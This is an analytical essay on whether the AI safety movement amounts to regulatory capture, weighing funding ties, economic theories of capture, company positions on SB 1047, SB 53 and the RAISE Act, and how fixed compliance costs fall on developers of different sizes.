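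Johnston (2026) makes the opposite accusation in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in Model Republic. Model Republic is a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that attacked safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The busiest accounts included those of people tied to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House.

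Johnston's study documents who posted and when, but his method can't establish the "concerted messaging campaign" he infers. He selected accounts because they promoted the attacks, so the sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. Critics could also have posted at the same time without coordinating, since Coxon's posts had been viewed 173 million times and people who disagreed with him had good reason to respond immediately. Johnston himself names several prolific critics with no known ties to the industry.

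Both articles present similar statements made by connected people at the same time as a sign of a plan, but people who already agree would behave in much the same way. A budget, a set of instructions or a payment would be better evidence. Model Republic's later investigation of influencers comes closest to providing this, because at least one post was a declared advertisement for Build American AI, though that isn't evidence about the many critics who weren't paid.

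### What follows from a donation

Donors usually support people who already agree with them, so a grant followed by a favourable report doesn't show that the grant changed anyone's mind. A change of position soon after a large gift would be stronger evidence of influence.

Money can still have a large effect without changing anyone's opinion, because it determines how many people can work on a subject full-time. Coefficient Giving's grants have increased the number of researchers who study how AI might escape human control, so a long list of researchers who fear this is weaker evidence of danger than if they had come to the subject independently. Likewise, 80 paid influencers who praise chip exports don't amount to 80 independent opinions.

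An advocate's funding or employer doesn't make an argument wrong. SB 53 doesn't let California block a model, whether the person who points this out works for Encode or for Andreessen Horowitz. Dean Ball's earlier warning about path dependency didn't become weaker when OpenAI hired him. Readers can check the first claim against the law and judge the second by its reasoning.

Funding matters more when readers have to trust the speaker. Readers have no published calculation to check when an Anthropic researcher estimates a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, or when an investor predicts that a rule will destroy start-ups. It is then reasonable to ask what the speaker stands to gain, and to give more weight to people who say things their funders would rather not hear.

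## Is the safety agenda regulatory capture?

David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and others on the tech right say that AI safety advocates are helping a few large companies shut out their rivals, and they call this regulatory capture. Advocates can have this effect even if they are open about their funding and believe everything they say. The term has a long history in economics, and people use it for several different accusations.

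### What economists mean by capture

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies can't coerce people themselves, so they try to use the government's power to do it. They may want subsidies, fixed prices or limits on substitute products. But Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter its market, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't let a new major airline start since 1938.

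Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article. His examples are still used, though. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a conservative column in The Alpena News, cites the same airline board he did, as a warning about AI.

Critics of AI regulation rarely mention another of Stigler's findings, that politics tends to favour small firms within an industry. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Most recent AI bills also favour small developers, through exemptions.

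In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how such rules win public support. As a government economist in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who sold illegal alcohol and supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the same laws on moral grounds. The Baptists don't have to be dishonest, or even know the bootleggers, for both to get what they want.

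Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much stricter standard than Stigler's. Under their standard, someone who alleges capture must describe the public interest in a way that others could dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that a company profits from a rule isn't enough, since nearly every rule benefits somebody.

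In The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the political scientist Philip Wallach calls this definition exceptionally demanding. Even the airline board may not meet it. Failing to prove capture by this standard therefore doesn't clear a company of suspicion, but the standard does specify what evidence to look for.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Under weak capture, special interests make a regulation worse, but it still does more good than harm. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. So even if Anthropic had bent SB 53 somewhat in its own favour, that wouldn't by itself be a reason to repeal the law.

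### The charge against Anthropic

Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed AI was dangerous, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies. He added that people who receive salaries or grants for spreading alarm about AI are probably bootleggers too. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which he said had helped the biggest banks.

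Sacks directed the charge at Anthropic in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay about his hopes and fears for AI. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for the wave of state AI laws.

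Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress hadn't acted. He compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine. He also argued that simple rules now, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could prevent the kind of harsh reaction that held back nuclear power.

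Dario Amodei answered a week later in a company statement. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them made no sense. He added that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it.

His point about customers is weaker than it sounds. A start-up that builds an accounting tool on Claude is a customer, but one that trains its own frontier model is a rival, and Anthropic could profit from having many customers and no rivals. The exemption is a better answer because it protects rivals too, although small companies that train very large models still have some duties under SB 53.

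The two sides argued again in August 2026. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that Amodei had predicted Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but he denied that this would leave only one or a few companies. Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

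These exchanges mix up three accusations: that the people warning about AI don't mean it, that companies support safety rules to block competitors, and that the rules would favour large companies whatever anyone intends. Evidence about people's beliefs can help show whether they are sincere, and lobbying records can help show what the companies want. The effect on competition depends on what the rules cost and who has to follow them.

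### Do they believe their own warnings?

In September 2026, the conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway accused people who raise alarm about AI of insincerity. She said they want control over AI after Trump leaves office, so that they can censor speech and "keep anybody else out for decades to come" (LaChance, 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*).

A month later the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied to this kind of suspicion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He is close to the safety movement, but most of his evidence is public. He starts with people who have no AI company to promote, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

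Some people have also left jobs or risked money to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Their behaviour is hard to explain as a plan to raise the value of AI companies.

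Alexander's other main argument is about timing. Amodei took part in a recorded debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI and was publicly worrying about a race between AI developers. That year he hired Page Hedley as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested to the company's executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

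The idea of coordinating to avoid a race is at least nine years old and predates Anthropic, so Amodei can't have invented it to protect the company's lead. Sam Altman also wrote about the danger of superhuman AI in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI.

Alexander's survey evidence may overstate how common the worry is if worried researchers were more likely to respond. Beliefs from 2013 also can't explain every clause that a company's lobbyists request in 2026. Sincere people are good at persuading themselves that their own success serves the public. Amodei has an unusually strong reason to do so, because Anthropic's founders argued from the start that safety-minded people should be building frontier models. If that argument is wrong, he could honestly mistake his company's interest for the public's.

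Alexander also treats regulatory capture as one of several corporate plots and argues that the evidence rules them all out. The evidence does rule out a plot in which nobody believes the warnings, but companies could still profit from regulation that others sincerely support, as the bootleggers did from the laws Yandle's Baptists backed.

### Which companies wanted the rules?

If large AI companies were using safety bills to keep out competitors, one would expect them to have supported those bills. The table shows the public positions of four AI developers and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that has campaigned hardest against the bills.

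| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments instead; later said it could "live with it" | Welcomed the deal under which Hochul signed it | For |
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed | Supported, after early doubts | Against the 2025 moratorium, for a federal standard |
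| Google | Objected and asked for major changes | No endorsement | No endorsement | For |
| Meta | Opposed | No endorsement; later called it a positive step | Opposed through the AI Alliance, a group it co-founded | For |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | For |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the three bills in their final form, and all four developers opposed it or tried to change it. Google and Meta have been on the same side as Andreessen Horowitz on most of these questions, although the firm says it defends "Little Tech" against companies like them. A large company's opposition to a rule suggests that it expects to lose more from the rule than it would gain from weaker competition, even if the rule would hurt its rivals more.

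The best evidence that companies wanted to block rivals is Altman's request for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead. But in a post that month, OpenAI proposed exempting companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold from licences and audits, which would have spared most start-ups while they were small. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. OpenAI was much bigger by then and had more to protect, so it was an odd time to drop the idea if he had wanted licensing to keep out competitors.

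Anthropic is the only company in the table that endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Karpf thinks Amodei wants the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would cost Anthropic little and force other companies to catch up. This explanation fits the record better than Sacks's, but the companies that would have to catch up are OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, not start-ups. SB 53 can't have given Anthropic much of an advantage over them, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had published safety frameworks before it passed.

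Anthropic's early doubts about the RAISE Act also fit poorly with Sacks's account. In June 2025 Clark worried publicly that the bill's fines could endanger smaller companies. He may have said so partly for show, but a company that wanted to hurt smaller rivals could have stayed silent.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The researchers interviewed experts from government, academia, think tanks and advocacy groups in 17 sessions in January and February 2024, excluding anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies try to influence that policy.

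Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed attempts to use regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said that AI companies hadn't yet turned their products into a successful business and so weren't trying to protect one. The other thought regulatory barriers to competitors made no sense for an industry with billion-dollar training runs.

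The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company can set the agenda by deciding which risks officials talk about, or by publishing a voluntary standard that lawmakers later copy. The examples included both Anthropic's 2023 safety policy and the argument that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy.

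The sample is small, and one of the experts' main arguments is out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI now have billions of dollars in quarterly revenue to protect, so the expert who saw nothing worth defending in 2024 might answer differently today. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a more durable reason for doubt. It says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, although large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. Ball worries more that professions threatened by AI, such as medicine and law, could capture a regulator.

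### What a fixed cost does to a smaller company

Rules can help large companies even if those companies fought them, because small developers have less revenue to cover the cost of compliance. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman applies this point to drugs and banks. Large drug makers can afford to prove that a medicine works far more easily than small innovators can. Peltzman also thinks the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. But the number of small American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

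Suppose complying with an AI law costs $10 million a year. That would pay for 25 people at $400,000 each, roughly what Karpf says Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs. The $10 million figure is probably too high for a law like SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, but it might be too low for one that also requires extensive outside testing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

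$10 million ÷ $500 million = 2 percent

$10 million ÷ $68 billion ≈ 0.015 percent

The same rule would take about 136 times as large a share of the smaller company's revenue. Companies smaller than that would lose an even larger share unless they were exempt.

| Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | Position under existing law or proposals |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20 percent | Exempt from most of SB 53 |
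| $500 million | 2 percent | At SB 53's line for large developers |
| $5 billion | 0.2 percent | At the FRONTIER Act's revenue line for compulsory verification |
| $68 billion | 0.015 percent | Above every line |

Critics are right that safety rules can favour incumbents without anyone intending it. But the exemptions prevent most of the harm from compliance costs, because the companies that would have to spend 20 percent of their revenue on compliance are exempt. Anyone who argues that a bill would crush start-ups should identify the start-ups that its exemptions don't cover.

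A company just above the $500 million revenue line is in the worst position. Its exempt rivals pay little or nothing, and Anthropic pays a negligible share of its revenue. If a developer with $495 million in revenue signs a $10 million contract, compliance could use up all the money from the contract. The developer might put off growing or sell itself to Google. It would still have to comply after a sale, because SB 53 counts affiliated companies' revenue together, but Google already has the staff to do the work.

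Only companies that train very large models have this problem. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at typical efficiency. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is nearly $140 million, so the $10 million would add about 7 percent. For a billion-dollar run, it would add 1 percent. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* reports Alexander's estimate that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training. That estimate is reasonable for the largest developers but too low for a company that has just reached the threshold.

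Legislators could make the threshold less abrupt by adding duties gradually, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act together would already do to some extent. SB 53 also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which gives a growing company some time to prepare. Exempting small companies has a drawback, however, because their models can be dangerous too.

Large companies can also benefit from their expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI may expose the public to capture. Officials who know they don't understand a technology ask for help from people who do, and many of those people work for the dominant companies. No revenue exemption can prevent this, since a start-up that is exempt from a rule may still suffer because larger companies advised the government on what "safe" should mean.

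The Trump administration's secret review framework shows how regulatory capture can happen, because large companies saw it and most open-source developers didn't. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated. His argument fits the secret framework but not SB 53, which requires large companies to publish more.

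### Is the safety movement too close to Anthropic?

Some of the most detailed criticism of Anthropic's influence comes from effective altruists. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the movement's online forum, describes how many effective altruists joined AI companies because they saw AI safety as a priority. Some of those companies became valuable enough to make their staff rich. The staff now give money to effective altruist organisations, including ones that evaluate and oversee the same companies, which can weaken the oversight even if nobody plans it.

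*Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), from Pirate Wires, a publication popular on the tech right, expects stock market listings to free well over $100 billion for philanthropy. Many safety groups previously relied on Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Anthropic sells a real product, so courts would have no reason to claw back its employees' donations as they did with grants tied to FTX. But groups can come to depend more heavily on donations that are safer. If a group gets half its budget from people whose wealth is in Anthropic stock, a law that cut the company's value by 20 percent could cost the group a tenth of its income.

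This worry dates back to at least 2023, when a commenter on Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* urged effective altruists to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry".

Karpf, who isn't part of the movement, applies the same concern to Amodei's plan for evaluators to work inside Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He points out that bank supervisors, who also work inside the companies they watch, have legal authority that Anthropic's evaluators lack.

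So far, the public record contains more evidence of conflicts of interest than of bad decisions caused by them. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was trying to weaken it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a treaty that would end Anthropic's main business. But these two groups are the movement's most independent members, and a group that needs Anthropic's money could go easy on the company in ways that are hard to see. One could test this by comparing how such groups respond when Anthropic and OpenAI break similar promises.

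Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that supporters of regulation hadn't thought much about how capture might make catastrophe more likely. Another commenter replied that nearly all the policy people they knew had considered it. Advocates have good reason to consider it, because a captured regulator might certify a dangerous model as safe and leave the public worse protected than before.

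### The same tests for the other side

Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive" capture when an industry weakens regulation that would have served the public. Companies that lobby against AI rules can be accused of this, and the same tests of sincerity, intent and effect apply to them.

Most of the critics pass the test of sincerity for the same reasons Amodei does. Adam Thierer was defending permissionless innovation years before the current AI companies mattered, and plenty of economists with no AI investments distrust regulators. Wei and colleagues list Andreessen's 2023 essay among accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's own interests. That description is fair, since his firm invests in AI start-ups, but a financial interest doesn't show that he is lying. He would still count as a bootlegger under his own rule about people with a financial interest.

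These companies clearly intend to change policy. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president helped fund a super PAC network for that purpose, and Google and Meta have supported preemption. Weak rules can benefit them even without a conspiracy, because the public would bear most of the cost of a disaster too large for a company to pay for.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, argue that AI companies' influence over regulation is a growing threat to the rule of law. Timothy Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, says Trump is foolish to think AI needs no regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design the rules. People can therefore fear capture and still want stricter rules, written with less help from the companies.

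Two events come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. In 2024 California's legislature adopted much of the change Anthropic had requested to SB 1047's enforcement. This was Anthropic's clearest success in altering a safety bill, and it weakened the bill, which is the opposite of what Sacks accuses the company of doing. In 2026 Trump delayed signing his order on frontier models, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, and later signed a weaker version.

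In both cases, people with a stake in AI companies asked for lighter rules, and policy moved in that direction. To call either case capture, a critic would also have to show that the stricter version would have served the public better. Sacks would deny this in both cases, and Amodei would deny it for SB 1047.
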